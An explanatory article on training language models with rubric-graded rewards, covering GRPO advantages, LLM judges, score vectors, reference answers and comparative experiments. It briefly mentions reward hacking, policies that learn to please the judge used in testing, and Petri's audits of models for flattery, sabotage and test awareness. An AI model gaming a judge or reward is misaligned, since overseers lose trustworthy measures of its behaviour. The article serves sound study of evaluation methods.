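# Scoring open-ended AI answers with a rubric: LLM judges, criterion-level score vectors and reference rollouts

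## Training a model on tasks that have no answer key

A language model first learns to predict text. Its developers then train it further to answer questions and follow instructions well, and much of this later training is reinforcement learning. The model answers a prompt, some procedure scores the answer, and the model's parameters are updated to make high-scoring answers more likely. The score is called the *reward*, and the model being trained is called the *policy*. In this phase, the policy learns what a good answer is only through the reward, so developers need a way to compute the reward for many thousands of answers without having a person read each one.

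Answers to a mathematics problem with a known solution are easy to score. If the solution is 42, a few lines of code can compare the policy's final answer with it and give a reward of 1 for a match and 0 otherwise. Programming tasks work much the same way, with a set of tests in place of the solution. Researchers call this kind of reward a *verifiable reward*.

A request for a short story has no single correct answer to match, and neither does a parent's question about a child with a fever. Two good stories may not share a sentence. One sound reply to the parent might start by asking the child's age, and another by listing the signs that call for a doctor that night. A program that compared either reply with a single stored text would mark down good work for being different. Older automatic metrics had this fault because they counted the words an output shared with a reference text. Wolfe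 notes in *Rubric-Based Rewards for RL*, an overview of the field, that these metrics tend to correlate poorly with human preferences.

### One training step

The policy answers the same prompt several times, with random sampling so that the answers differ. Each complete answer is a *rollout*, and the G rollouts for one prompt form a *group*. Each rollout gets a reward, and its *advantage* is how far that reward lies above or below the group's average. The update then raises the probability of the tokens (words and pieces of words) in rollouts with a positive advantage and lowers it for tokens in rollouts with a negative one. The process repeats with the next batch of prompts.

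The usual recipe for the advantage comes from *DeepSeekMath* (2024), the report on a mathematics model from the Chinese company DeepSeek, which introduced Group Relative Policy Optimization, or GRPO. For rewards r₁ to r_G, the advantage of rollout i is

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \mathrm{mean}(r_1, \dots, r_G)}{\mathrm{std}(r_1, \dots, r_G)}$$

where std is the standard deviation, a measure of spread. Every token in the rollout gets the same A_i. The older method, Proximal Policy Optimization, needs a second network, typically about as large as the policy, to estimate what reward to expect. GRPO uses the group's average for that and saves the memory. The price is more sampling: *DeepSeekMath* drew 64 rollouts per question.

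Suppose four rollouts of the short story score 0.9, 0.7, 0.7 and 0.5. The mean is 0.7 and the standard deviation is about 0.14, so the advantages are +1.41, 0, 0 and −1.41. The update makes the best story more likely and the worst less likely, and the two in the middle have no effect.

Now suppose the rewards are 0.72, 0.70, 0.70 and 0.68. The advantages are the same as before because dividing by the spread removes the scale, so a near-tie changes the policy as much as a real difference does. With right-or-wrong rewards, the same division favours lopsided questions, as the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) points out: a lone correct answer among sixteen gets an advantage of +3.87, while a correct answer in a group that is half right gets +1. That may be tolerable when a program checks the answers, but when the reward is somebody's opinion, a gap of 0.02 could easily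 be noise, which the division amplifies. Some developers therefore leave the division out. Mehta and Chen (2026), in *What RL on Expert-Built Tasks Teaches Nemotron 3.5 Super*, only subtract the mean, which would give advantages of ±0.2 for the first group and ±0.02 for the second.

If all four stories earn 0.7, every numerator is zero. The spread is zero too, so implementations add a small constant to the denominator, as *OR Else* (2026) does in its version of the formula, and every advantage comes out as 0. The group then contributes nothing to training, whether the stories were all superb or all dreadful. Mehta and Chen drop such groups. A scorer who gives every decent answer 8 out of 10 may therefore be fair but useless for training. The reward has to distinguish between answers that the same model wrote to the same prompt, which is hard on open-ended tasks because those answers are often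 very similar.

### The judge and the rubric

When a task has no answer key, the rewards usually come from an *LLM judge*, a language model prompted to evaluate another model's answers. In the simplest setup, the judge reads the task prompt and one rollout and returns a score from 1 to 10.

A *rubric* gives the judge a list of K written criteria, often with weights. Each *criterion* names one requirement or quality, which the judge scores separately. The judge returns K scores, called the *score vector*, and a further rule combines them into the single reward that the training step needs. The rest of the step is unchanged. Researchers prefer several criteria mainly because a single overall score doesn't show which qualities it rewards. Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Rubrics as Rewards*, observe that a verifiable reward is the case where K = 1, the weight is 1 and an exact check replaces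 the judge's opinion. Using a judge and more criteria changes how much the reward can be trusted. According to *A Cheap Verifier is Good Enough* (2026), rubrics extend reinforcement learning to open-ended tasks but make it depend strongly on the quality of whatever does the checking.

Gunjal and colleagues print a short rubric for a medical question. A man of 50 who weighs 65 kg has dangerously acidic blood, with a pH of 7.05. How much sodium bicarbonate should he get in the first four hours? In condensed form, with doses in milliequivalents (mEq), the rubric runs:

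| Criterion | Type | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| Applies the formula base deficit × body weight × 0.3 | Essential | 5 |
| Recommends about 150 mEq over the first four hours | Essential | 5 |
| Explains why doctors correct only part of the deficit at first | Important | 4 |
| Shows the arithmetic: 40 × 65 × 0.3 = 780 mEq | Important | 3 |
| Uses the patient's weight and blood values accurately | Important | 3 |
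| Reads the base deficit as a sign of severe acidosis | Optional | 2 |
| Gives the full dose and leaves out the danger of overcorrection | Pitfall | −1 |

A program could check part of this rubric by searching for "150 mEq", but a judge has to assess the explanation of why the dose should fall so far below the calculated 780. Under these weights, a reply that does the sum correctly and then recommends all 780 mEq at once, with no warning, could earn 13 points and lose 1, for a score of 12 out of 22, although it is the reply most likely to hurt the patient. In their training runs with a weighted sum, Gunjal and colleagues replaced these weights with a fixed value for each type of criterion. A pitfall counted for 0.9, almost as much as an essential item, at 1.0.

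Other rubrics look similar. In HealthBench, OpenAI's collection of medical conversations for testing models, each rubric item consists of a criterion, a positive or negative number of points, and a note of whether the answer met the criterion (*OpenAIs HealthBench in Action*, 2025). *Online Rubrics Elicitation from Pairwise Comparisons* (Rezaei, Vacareanu and colleagues, 2025) includes a chemistry rubric with twenty criteria, six of them negative. The largest penalty is 10 points, for an answer that contains a geometrically impossible molecule. All of these criteria are yes-or-no questions, but many judges instead grade the answer on each criterion, usually from 0 to 10.

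Experts can write the rubrics, but they are expensive. For HealthBench, 262 physicians wrote 48,562 criteria for 5,000 conversations, or about ten per conversation, according to the survey *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (Chen, Han and colleagues, 2026). Language models can write rubrics far more cheaply. GPT-4o wrote them for the roughly 20,000 medical questions used by Gunjal and colleagues, working from an existing answer to each question. Chen and colleagues also describe mixed arrangements, in which a model drafts the criteria and experts correct the draft once before judges apply it at scale.

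It is unclear whether paying experts to write rubrics is worthwhile. Gunjal and colleagues trained the same small model on HealthBench prompts with different rubrics and tested it on 1,000 other HealthBench prompts. It scored 34.8% with physicians' rubrics, 35.9% with model-written rubrics based on an existing good answer, and 32.0% with model-written rubrics produced without one. The first two scores are effectively tied. Rezaei and colleagues found that human-written rubrics beat model-written ones on seven of nine measures, for example by 61.0 to 58.8 on their set of everyday prompts. The two results are probably consistent, because the prompt Rezaei and colleagues used to generate rubrics doesn't mention an existing answer, which makes their comparison resemble the weaker of the two model-written conditions. On this evidence, rubrics need some source of expert knowledge, and a good answer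 may provide it about as well as a hand-written list of criteria.

### Reference rollout, reference answer, reference policy

The word "reference" turns up in this field with three unrelated meanings, and papers do not always say which one they intend.

A *reference rollout* is another rollout given to the judge only for comparison with the one it is scoring. Nobody has checked it, and it may well be the worse of the two.

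A *reference answer* is a text written or chosen in advance as an example of a good answer. An expert or a stronger model may write it. The 150 mEq in the bicarbonate rubric comes from one. Developers can use reference answers to help write rubrics or put them directly into the judge's prompt. In the HealthBench comparison above, a model trained with a judge that gave one overall mark scored 23.9% when the judge had no reference answer and 31.7% when it had one. Developers also use reference answers to preserve a style. *GLM-5* (2026), the technical report on a Chinese model of that name, describes using expert human responses to counter the wordy, formulaic prose that models drift into when they learn only from model output.

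A *reference policy* is a model, usually a frozen copy of the policy from before reinforcement learning began. The judge doesn't use it. Training penalizes the policy as its token probabilities move away from those of the reference policy. The penalty is a coefficient β times the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far apart two probability distributions are. It is meant to keep the policy from producing strange text that happens to score well, which is a form of reward hacking. When all the rewards in a group are equal, every advantage is zero and only this penalty can change the policy. Developers disagree about how large the penalty should be. *DeepSeekMath* uses a β of 0.04, Rezaei and colleagues use 0.01, and Mehta and Chen use no penalty.

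A single system can combine different meanings of "reference". Rezaei and colleagues sample answers from the reference policy and the current one, and a language model identifies the differences and turns them into new criteria. The answers from the reference policy are ordinary rollouts, with no guarantee of quality.

### From one number to a list of criteria

Before judges and rubrics, developers mostly trained models on human comparisons, a method called reinforcement learning from human feedback. People picked the better of two answers, and a separate network, the reward model, learned from their choices to give every answer a single number. *Seeing the Forest and the Trees* (2026), a survey of reward models, gives the usual training rule, which is that the probability that people prefer answer A to answer B should equal σ(R(A) − R(B)), where R is the reward model's number and σ maps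 any value to the range from 0 to 1. This works for any task on which people can state a preference, but it requires many thousands of comparisons. Wolfe explains that the network can also learn to score answers on incidental features such as length and formatting, and that the developer cannot directly specify which qualities should count.

Researchers adopted written criteria gradually. Shan and Shao (2026), in *A Survey on Rubric-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Language Models*, begin their history in 2022 with Constitutional AI, an Anthropic method in which a list of written principles guides a model's feedback on other answers. LLM judges spread after the release of GPT-4 in 2023, at first for testing models. In 2024 a method called Rule Based Rewards turned written rules directly into rewards for training safety behaviour. Verifiable rewards then produced large gains in mathematics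 and code, which made open-ended tasks seem neglected by comparison. In 2025 several groups began to use rubrics as training rewards for medicine, science and general instructions. Chen and colleagues divide this history into five phases. Wolfe describes a slow transition in which judge prompts grew more detailed until they were rubrics, and credits no single paper. The overlapping dates fit Wolfe's account better.

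By late 2026, training with rubric-graded rewards is common. Mehta and Chen call reinforcement learning on verifiable or rubric-graded rewards a standard stage of training. Their employer, Surge AI, sells expert-written tasks and rubrics and so has a commercial interest in that claim, but model developers' own reports also support it. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) describes replacing one-number reward models with rubric-guided data and a judging model for all tasks that are hard to verify. The policy itself is the judging model, and it learns to answer and evaluate at the same time. *GLM-5* describes using a mixture of fixed rules, learned reward models and judging models for writing, role-play and translation. Rubric-based training has also spread beyond written answers. Shan and Shao's list includes several methods for training agents, several for models that take in images as well as text, and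 one for an audio model.

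## Why one overall score is not enough

An open-ended answer has to meet several requirements, which can conflict. Suppose the parent of the child with a fever gets two replies. The first lists every danger sign but in dense clinical prose, and the second is clear and kind but leaves out an important sign. A judge gives the first reply 9 out of 10 for safety and 5 for clarity, and the second 6 for safety and 9 for clarity. With equal weights, the second reply has the higher average, 7.5 to 7. If safety counts double, the first has the higher average, about 7.7 to 7. The two tie when safety counts one and a third times as much as clarity.

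Any single number that ranks these replies contains an exchange rate of this kind. The rate stops mattering only when one reply is at least as good as the other on every criterion. A judge that returns one overall mark, or *holistic score*, has applied some rate between safety and clarity, but nobody can read it off the mark, and the judge may apply a different one to the next pair. When the judge returns a score vector instead, the developer sets the rate. Bhattarai, Boureima and colleagues (2026), in *Rubric-Grounded Reinforcement Learning*, write the difference in reward between two answers a and b as

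$$r(a) - r(b) = \sum_{j=1}^{K} \alpha_j\,[z_j(a) - z_j(b)]$$

where z_j is the score on criterion j, rescaled to run from 0 to 1, and α_j is that criterion's share of the total weight. A developer who dislikes a ranking can look at the terms one by one, find the criterion that caused it, and decide whether the score or the weight is at fault. The weights may still be bad, but at least they are in plain view.

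A verifiable reward, such as a check of a mathematical solution, avoids the problem because it amounts to a rubric with one criterion. Gunjal and colleagues compute a rubric reward as the sum of w_j c_j divided by the sum of the weights w_j, where c_j is 1 if the answer meets criterion j and 0 if it doesn't. With a single criterion, there is no other term to offset a failure. If the developer also wanted the solution to be readable, meeting one criterion could partly make up for failing the other.

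### Partial credit and noise

Using several scores also gives finer-grained rewards. A single mark from 1 to 10 has ten possible values, so similar rollouts will often get the same mark, and a group of rollouts with identical rewards contributes nothing to training. The six positive criteria in the bicarbonate rubric allow 21 different totals, even though each is scored yes or no. Bhattarai and colleagues call this partial credit, and it should matter most early in training, when nearly every answer fails as a whole but some get one or two things right.

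Their other argument is that separate errors cancel out. If the judge's errors on the K criteria are independent and each has variance τ², the weighted average has a variance of τ² divided by an effective number of criteria, (Σw_j)² / Σw_j². The bicarbonate rubric's positive weights give 22² / 88 = 5.5, so six unequally weighted criteria reduce noise about as well as five or six equally weighted ones.

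Independence is a lot to ask, though. One model scores all the criteria, often in a single reading, and its general impression of an answer may colour every score. Shen, Qiu and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Rubric Generation for Improving LLM Judge and Reward Modeling*, derive an upper bound on the chance that a rubric picks the worse of two answers. In the simplest case, with K equally weighted criteria, it is

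$$P(\text{wrong}) \le \exp\!\left(-\frac{K\mu^2}{2\sigma^2\,[1+(K-1)\rho]}\right)$$

Here μ is how strongly each criterion points to the better answer on average, σ² is the variance of its noise, and ρ is the correlation between the noise in any two criteria. If ρ is 0, every new criterion lowers the bound. If ρ is 0.5, ten criteria are equivalent to 1.8 independent ones, and no number of them is equivalent to more than 2. The derivation also needs μ to be positive. Each added criterion that tends to favour the worse answer makes the comparison less accurate.

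These arguments show that several scores can be better than one. Bhattarai and colleagues trained a model on rubrics drawn from roughly 100,000 scientific documents, and it earned 71.7% of the available reward on unseen questions. They compared it with versions that lacked this training, but a comparison with a model trained on a holistic score would have been more informative.

### Rubric rewards against a single mark

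Gunjal and colleagues ran that comparison. They trained the same policy, the small open model Qwen2.5-7B, under several rewards. Each run drew 16 rollouts per prompt and lasted 300 steps, with GPT-4o-mini as the judge. The rewards differed in what the judge read and in who combined the criteria:

| Reward | What the judge reads besides the prompt and answer | What the judge returns | What combines the criteria |
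|---|---|---|---|
| Direct Likert | Nothing | One mark, 1–10 | The judge |
| Reference Likert | A reference answer | One mark, 1–10 | The judge |
| Implicit aggregation | The whole rubric, written for this prompt | One mark, 1–10 | The judge |
| Explicit aggregation | The same rubric, one criterion at a time | Yes or no per criterion | Code, with fixed weights |
| Predefined rubric | Four generic criteria, the same for all prompts | Yes or no per criterion | Code, with equal weights |

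A Likert score is a rating on a fixed scale. Implicit aggregation beat the direct Likert reward by a relative margin of up to 31% on HealthBench and up to 7% on GPQA-Diamond, a set of graduate-level multiple-choice science questions. Explicit aggregation also improved on the untrained policy, but implicit aggregation did best overall. Gunjal and colleagues describe fixed weighted sums as easier to interpret but brittle and hard to tune.

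The 31% overstates what the criteria themselves contribute, because the rubrics came from reference answers that the direct Likert judge was not given. In the smaller HealthBench comparison from the previous section, the plain mark achieved 23.9%. Showing the judge a reference answer added 7.8 points, and turning that answer into criteria added another 4.2.

Criteria seem to help on their own. When Qwen-7B-Instruct, a small model, wrote the rubrics without a reference answer, the trained policy still scored 31.9%. Qwen-7B-Instruct is unlikely to have known more medicine than the judge, so a judge probably does better when given a fixed list of things to look for than when asked for an overall opinion.

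The choice of test also favours rubrics. HealthBench is scored by rubric, and GPT-4o-mini did the scoring in both training and testing, so a policy that had merely learned to produce answers this judge scores highly would also score well on the test. GPQA-Diamond doesn't have this problem, and the gain there was much smaller.

Rubrics may help weak judges most. Gunjal and colleagues built 3,027 pairs, each with a clinician-approved answer and a version that another model had made subtly worse, and asked judges of different sizes to score both. With a rubric in the prompt, judges of every size scored the better answer higher more often, and the smallest judges improved most. The pattern was less clear in training, where replacing the direct Likert reward with the implicit one raised the policy's score by 4.7 points with a 7-billion-parameter judge, 0.1 with a 14-billion one, 0.8 with a 32-billion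 one and 2.6 with GPT-4o-mini.

The success of the implicit form complicates the argument about exchange rates. The judge reads the criteria and returns one number, which again hides how it trades one criterion against another, yet the policy learned more from that number than from the transparent sum. On this evidence, the improvement comes from giving the judge the criteria, and a developer who only wants a better policy could do that and use the judge's single score.

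However, this comparison provides little evidence about graded scores from 0 to 10 or better weights, because the explicit reward used yes-or-no verdicts and one hand-picked weight for each type of criterion. The labels marking criteria as essential, important and so on may not have helped much either. In a separate experiment, the policy scored 37.2% with the full rubrics and 38.8% without these labels.

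Research on essay grading, which measures agreement with human raters, is just as mixed. *Prosa* (2026), a test of chatbots in Brazilian Portuguese, makes the usual argument for separate criteria, that judging one criterion is simpler, while a holistic score needs a strong judge to combine many considerations reliably. *Rubric-Based AES with LLM Ensembles* (2026) cites earlier work in which giving an overall mark was harder for language models than scoring separate criteria, but easier for people. In its own results, replacing one human rater with a model did not lower agreement within the group on 91 of 103 separate criteria.

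Other studies found lower agreement with separate scores than with one overall score. *LLM Essay Scoring Under Holistic and Analytic Rubrics* (2026) reports its highest agreement on a collection with one overall mark per essay. On a collection with six separate dimensions, the best setup reached only 0.321, where 1 is perfect agreement. The essays also differ between the collections, so the gap may not come from splitting the score. *Quantifying the Statistical Effect of Rubric Modifications on Human-Autorater Agreement* (2026) tests splitting more directly. On one data set, splitting the rubric cut GPT-4o's agreement with people from 0.536 to 0.167. The rule for combining the scores probably contributed to the drop. It ranked one text above another only if that text scored no lower on any criterion, so a single mistaken score could prevent a correct ranking.

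### Scores that nobody adds up

A score vector is also useful to people who never turn it into a reward. Petri is an open-source tool for finding troubling behaviour in language models. Anthropic released it in October 2025 and has used it to assess every Claude model since Claude Sonnet 4.5. Meridian Labs, a nonprofit that evaluates AI, has since taken over its development. Petri 3.0 came out in 2026.

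In a Petri test, an "auditor" model invents a scenario and plays the user in a conversation of up to 30 turns with the model under test. A judge model then reads the transcript. Meridian Labs' *Inspect Petri* lists 38 built-in dimensions, including unprompted flattery, concretely dangerous conduct and awareness of being in a test. The judge scores the transcript from 1 to 10 on each dimension and adds a short justification for every score above 1, citing particular messages so that readers can check the score.

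A total of these scores would mean very little. A high score is bad on most dimensions but good on a few, such as "admirable". Reversing the signs would fix that, but the harder problem is deciding how much admirable behaviour makes up for one act of sabotage. Some dimensions describe the test rather than the tested model. They record whether the auditor failed to set up a coherent scenario, whether the conversation went in circles, and whether the setup was believable. Meridian Labs' *Interpreting Results* tells users to look at these first, because the other scores from a failed test are noise. Weights can't account for this, because a broken scenario should make users ignore the model's honesty score rather than lower it.

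Meridian Labs averages scores only across repeated runs and within one dimension. It recommends comparing two models dimension by dimension under an unchanged rubric, because the judge is more consistent within a rubric than it is accurate on an absolute scale. This approach works because a person reads the results. GRPO needs one number per rollout, so a developer who trains on a score vector has to decide how much weight to give each dimension.

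### When a rubric does worse than no rubric

Shen and colleagues found that using a rubric does not reliably improve a judge's accuracy, although the experiments by Gunjal and colleagues might suggest that nearly any rubric helps. They gave two judges, GPT-4o and Llama 3.1-405B, pairs of answers and counted how often each chose the right one. Each judge wrote its own rubrics. Some pairs came from JudgeBench, which has 350 difficult pairs on knowledge, reasoning, mathematics and coding, all written by GPT-4o. The others came from Preference Proxy Evaluations (PPE), about 10,200 pairs from a public chatbot site where people had voted for the better answer. The table gives the percentage of correct choices.

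| Rubric | GPT-4o, JudgeBench | GPT-4o, PPE | Llama, JudgeBench | Llama, PPE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 55.6 | 67.1 | 57.4 | 66.9 |
| Written from the prompt alone | 42.9 | 55.2 | 41.5 | 56.7 |
| Written from the prompt and sample answers | 66.8 | 64.7 | 56.0 | 65.9 |
| Refined, equal weights | 70.0 | 71.2 | 61.1 | 68.2 |
| Refined, weights adjusted for overlap | 73.3 | 73.7 | 64.8 | 70.9 |

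Using a rubric written from the prompt alone lowered both judges' accuracy by more than ten points on both tests, and to below chance (50%) on JudgeBench. Shen and colleagues blame generic criteria that add noise or distract the judge. Ties may also contribute, because two competent answers can easily satisfy every item on a generic checklist. Using sample answers to write the rubric helped a great deal, but the judges were still less accurate with a rubric than without one in three of the four comparisons.

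Shen and colleagues produce the refined rubrics with a procedure they call Recursive Rubric Decomposition. It starts with a rubric based on the prompt and eight sample answers. If more than two of the eight satisfy a criterion, the criterion is too broad to separate good answers, and a model breaks it into narrower ones. One filter then discards criteria that favour answers from a weak model over answers from a strong one, on the assumption that such criteria reward worse answers. Another filter discards near-duplicates. The cycle repeats until the filters have rejected 15 proposals. On JudgeBench, the average rubric grew from 7.4 criteria to about 20.

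The first filter is risky where people don't want the stronger model's answer, for example because they would prefer more caution or fewer words. Shen and colleagues acknowledge this and advise switching the filter off in such cases. Even so, their refined rubrics beat the unaided judge in every column of the table, by between 1.3 and 17.7 points. This is good evidence for using several criteria, provided somebody checks that each one distinguishes between answers and favours the better one. Without that check, a single overall score may well be safer.

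Training showed the same pattern with smaller differences. Shen and colleagues trained two small policies on 4,000 everyday prompts and tested them on BiGGen Bench, a set of open-ended tasks. The policy based on Qwen3-4B scored 78.5 overall when trained with a judge's direct preference, 79.2 with an ordinary rubric, and 82.8 with the refined rubric with adjusted weights. The Llama 3.1-8B policy scored 66.3, 66.9 and 71.1, respectively. In both cases, the ordinary rubric gained less than a point over the judge's direct preference.

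### Missing criteria

A rubric does not score qualities it leaves out, whereas a judge that forms an overall opinion can notice an unexpected fault. The BiGGen Bench safety scores suggest that this difference matters. The Llama policy scored 70.1 on safety before training, 70.8 after training with the plain judge, and 61.0 after training with the ordinary rubrics. The Qwen policy fell from 75.9 to 71.1 with the ordinary rubrics and barely changed with the plain judge. This is probably because rubrics for everyday requests seldom mention safety, so a policy could become less safe without lowering its rubric score. The refined rubrics avoided the loss, with safety scores of 70.9 for Llama and 79.5 for Qwen.

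Gunjal and colleagues found a smaller loss when they deliberately removed criteria. Rubrics with only the essential items led to a HealthBench score of 34.9%, compared with 37.2% for the full rubrics. Missing criteria may also help explain why implicit aggregation did so well. A judge that reads a rubric and then gives an overall mark can still deduct points for a problem the rubric's author didn't foresee, whereas a sum of the listed scores can't account for it.

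A holistic score can also neglect safety, and readers couldn't tell from the number alone. If a rubric is missing a criterion, readers can spot the gap and add it. Developers can also automate the search for missing criteria, as Rezaei and colleagues do by drawing new ones from the policy's own answers during training.

A list of criteria can also be too general to help. In experiments by Gunjal and colleagues, a predefined rubric asked whether an answer was correct, complete, concise and useful. The policy did worse with this rubric than with rubrics written for each prompt. They attributed this to missing detail about what each question required. A criterion such as "contains correct information" also requires the judge to know what is correct.

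### Missing knowledge

Chen, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Competence, Not Accuracy*, studied how far a judge can get without being told the right answer. In their model, the judge solves the problem for itself and approves an answer if it matches its own. Let c be the chance that the judge solves the problem correctly and k the number of possible answers. The judge then approves a right answer with probability c and a wrong one with probability (1 − c)/(k − 1). The chance that it scores a right answer above a wrong one, with ties counted as half, is

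$$\text{AUC} = \frac{1}{2} + \frac{ck-1}{2(k-1)}$$

A judge that solves problems no better than chance has c = 1/k, for which the formula gives 0.5, so its scores are useless. Real judges will probably do worse than the formula predicts for a given c, because models often make the same mistakes and a judge may accept an error it would have made itself.

The measurements mostly agree with the formula. Claude Sonnet solved 26.7% of five-option research mathematics problems, compared with 20% by guessing. The formula limits its AUC as a judge to 0.54, and its measured AUC was 0.49. On factual questions it solved 56.7%, and its AUC was 0.74, below the limit of 0.78. One of the five combinations of judge and task exceeded the limit. The smaller Claude Haiku had an AUC of 0.79 on GPQA-Diamond, where the limit was 0.69. Chen, Wei and colleagues suspect a problem with that measurement because they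 could not compare right and wrong answers to the same question, so a judge could score higher just by recognizing easy questions. Four open models from other developers showed the same general pattern, with scores near chance on mathematics and useful scores on factual questions.

The judge also decided whether to accept each proposed revision to an agent's written instructions. In mathematics, the final instructions scored 0.238 when the judge decided and 0.350 when revisions were accepted at random. Each condition had only two runs, but the result suggests that relying on a judge can be worse than choosing at random when the judge can't assess the task well.

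All of these tasks have a single right answer, and the judges had no rubric. Chen, Wei and colleagues limit their claim to that setting and note that a rubric can supply a standard the judge could not have worked out. With the bicarbonate rubric, for example, a judge that doesn't know the safe dose can still check whether a reply recommends about 150 mEq. But whoever writes the criterion has to supply that knowledge, because splitting "is this a good answer?" into ten questions doesn't add any.

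An experiment by Shen and colleagues comes close to isolating the effect. GPT-4o wrote the refined rubrics and applied them, weighting all criteria equally, and only the source of the sample answers changed. With samples from GPT-4o itself, the judge chose correctly on 57.4% of JudgeBench pairs, barely above the 55.6% it achieved with no rubric. When half the samples came from Gemini 2.5 Pro, a stronger model from Google, accuracy rose to 70.0%. When that half came from a small Llama model instead, accuracy fell to 54.3%.

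## How a judge turns a rubric into a list of scores

A judge applies a rubric by reading one long prompt and writing a short text, from which a program extracts the scores. *Focal Reward* (Huang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) includes its complete judge prompt, so readers can see each step of a call.

### One judge call

The prompt begins with the judge's task, which is to score two rollouts, A and B, criterion by criterion. The user's question and the two rollouts follow, each between markers that separate it from the instructions. The rubric comes next, with the number of criteria and a label on each one.

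A criterion's label determines how the judge scores it. A *hard rule* is a requirement that a rollout either meets or breaks, such as a safety condition or a format the user asked for. The judge writes "true" or "false", which the program converts to 10 or 0. A *principle* is a quality that comes in degrees, such as clarity or completeness, and the judge rates it with a whole number from 0 to 10. Verbal anchors define the scale: 9 or 10 is outstanding, 6 to 8 is good, 3 to 5 is mediocre and 0 to 2 is poor.

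The rest of the prompt requires the judge to check the hard rules, rate the principles, write a brief rationale that compares the rollouts, and give the scores, in that order. The judge must return all of this in a single JSON object, a text format that programs can read.

Suppose a user wants to know how a lighthouse works and asks for a first-person explanation by a lighthouse keeper, for a child. The rubric has three criteria: the text is in the first person (a hard rule), it is accurate, and a child could follow it. Rollout A is accurate and easy to follow, but it describes the keeper from the outside. Rollout B speaks as the keeper, but it gets a detail of the lens wrong and uses several hard words. The judge might write:

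```json
{
  "rationale": "A is accurate and simple but in the third person. B is in the first person but misdescribes the lens and uses hard words.",
  "rollout_A_scores": [false, 9, 9],
  "rollout_B_scores": [true, 6, 5]
}
```

After the conversion, A's scores are (0, 9, 9) and B's are (10, 6, 5).

Only a score's position in the list shows which criterion it belongs to, so the prompt requires one score per criterion, in rubric order. A program can reject a list that is too short or has a number where a hard rule needs "true" or "false", but it can't detect when the judge has swapped the accuracy and clarity scores. In *From Judgment Quality to Downstream Utility*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) use a safer format when a judge scores several criteria at once, which labels each verdict with the number of its criterion.

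Unreadable output can substantially lower a judge's accuracy. Xie, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Small Language Models as Judges for Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, tested two sizes of an existing judge that names the better of two answers. On science questions, its best accuracy was 67% on outputs the program could read, but 49% when unreadable outputs counted as errors.

### The score vector and its bounds

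Huang and colleagues treat the K scores that a rollout receives in one call as a single point:

$$(s_1, \dots, s_K) \in [0, S_{\max}]^K$$

Here s_k is the score on criterion k, and the expression on the right is the set of all lists of K numbers between 0 and S_max, which is usually 10. With three criteria and S_max = 10, these lists fill a cube with sides of length 10. Rollout A is at (0, 9, 9), B is at (10, 6, 5), and a perfect rollout is at (10, 10, 10). The reference rollout in the prompt can affect the scores, as the next section explains.

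The upper bound limits the influence of any single criterion, since two rollouts can differ by at most 10 on it. A hard rule that only one of them meets always produces this maximum gap. In the example, A trails by 10 on the first criterion and leads by 3 and 4 on the others, and the weights determine which rollout scores higher overall.

Having a maximum score also lets developers measure the room for improvement. If the weights are non-negative and sum to 1, a weighted average of scores stays between 0 and S_max, so dividing it by S_max gives a number from 0 to 1. Huang and colleagues use this number to estimate the *saturation* of a criterion, or how close the rollouts are to the top score. If A and B count equally, saturation is 0.5 for the first-person criterion, 0.75 for accuracy and 0.7 for clarity. The drawback of a maximum is that if two rollouts both earn a 10, the judge can't record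 that one is better.

### What a hard rule does

Huang and colleagues describe a real rollout much like A. A user asked the model to pretend to be Tong Chi Ming, a man living in the UK. One trained policy wrote a third-person profile with his age, education and hobbies. The profile scored between 7.8 and 9.0 on five principles and 2.0 on the hard rule requiring the first person. A single judge call can only give 0 or 10 on a hard rule, so 2.0 must be an average over several calls, and the judge must have wrongly accepted the third-person text in some of them.

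Otherwise good answers that miss the main requirement seem to be common. *KWBench* (Maloo, 2026) tested 16 models on 223 tasks from professional work, each with some mandatory criteria. The best model met all the mandatory criteria on only 27.9% of tasks. Answers that failed a mandatory criterion still met about half of the other criteria. Maloo gives such an answer a total score of zero. In the format used by Huang and colleagues, the answer gets a zero in the position for the failed criterion, which counts heavily against it, but keeps its other scores.

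The instructions also determine how strict a yes-or-no criterion is. In a judge prompt from *Rubrics to Tokens* (2026), even a minor inaccuracy rules out a "yes". In the prompt's example, a text must use the second person, and one sentence that doesn't is enough to fail it. By that standard, a lighthouse story that slips into the third person once would get the same 0 as rollout A. This strictness makes sense for a safety condition, but on a matter of style it gives the policy no credit for almost complying.

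The judge also needs a convention for scoring undesirable behaviour. Zhang and colleagues tell it to report whether the behaviour is present, so a concise answer gets "false" for "is overly verbose". A negative weight turns a "true" into a penalty. Xie and colleagues rephrase each fault as something to avoid, so "yes" is always good and all weights are positive. Both conventions work, but a judge that confuses them would reward the fault. Zhang and colleagues put worked examples in the prompt to prevent this.

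### Three design choices

Many developers, including Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2026) in *Grad2Reward*, use the simpler format of explicit aggregation, in which the judge gives a true-or-false verdict on one criterion per call. Choosing between these formats means deciding how fine-grained the scores should be, whether the judge explains each verdict before or after giving it, and how many criteria it scores per call.

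Zhang and colleagues tested these choices one at a time. They trained two small policies, with 1.5 and 1.7 billion parameters, on medical and science questions from Gunjal and colleagues' datasets. Each policy generated eight rollouts per prompt, and the judge was either Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct or OpenAI's open model GPT-OSS-20B. By default, the judge wrote a critique and then gave a true-or-false verdict, on one criterion per call. A stronger model, GPT-OSS-120B, graded each trained policy on two tests in its subject. With two policies, two judges, two subjects and two tests per subject, there were 16 comparisons for every design choice.

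The table shows how each change affected the trained policies. The averages come from the published test scores, in points out of 100.

| Change from the standard arrangement | Better than standard | Average change, 3B judge | Average change, 20B judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rating from 0 to 10 | 10 of 16 | +0.4 | +1.1 |
| Critique after the verdict | 12 of 16 | +1.8 | less than +0.1 |
| No critique | 8 of 16 | +0.8 | −0.2 |
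| All criteria in one call | 6 of 16 | −1.2 | −0.4 |

All of these effects are small, and many of the individual differences are no larger than the variation between repeated runs.

### Finer scores without better accuracy

Ratings won 10 of the 16 comparisons, which is weak evidence by itself, since 16 coin tosses give at least 10 heads about 23% of the time. The results were more convincing with the 20B judge, where ratings won 7 of 8. With the 3B judge they won only 3 of 8, perhaps because a weak judge can't use the middle of the scale meaningfully.

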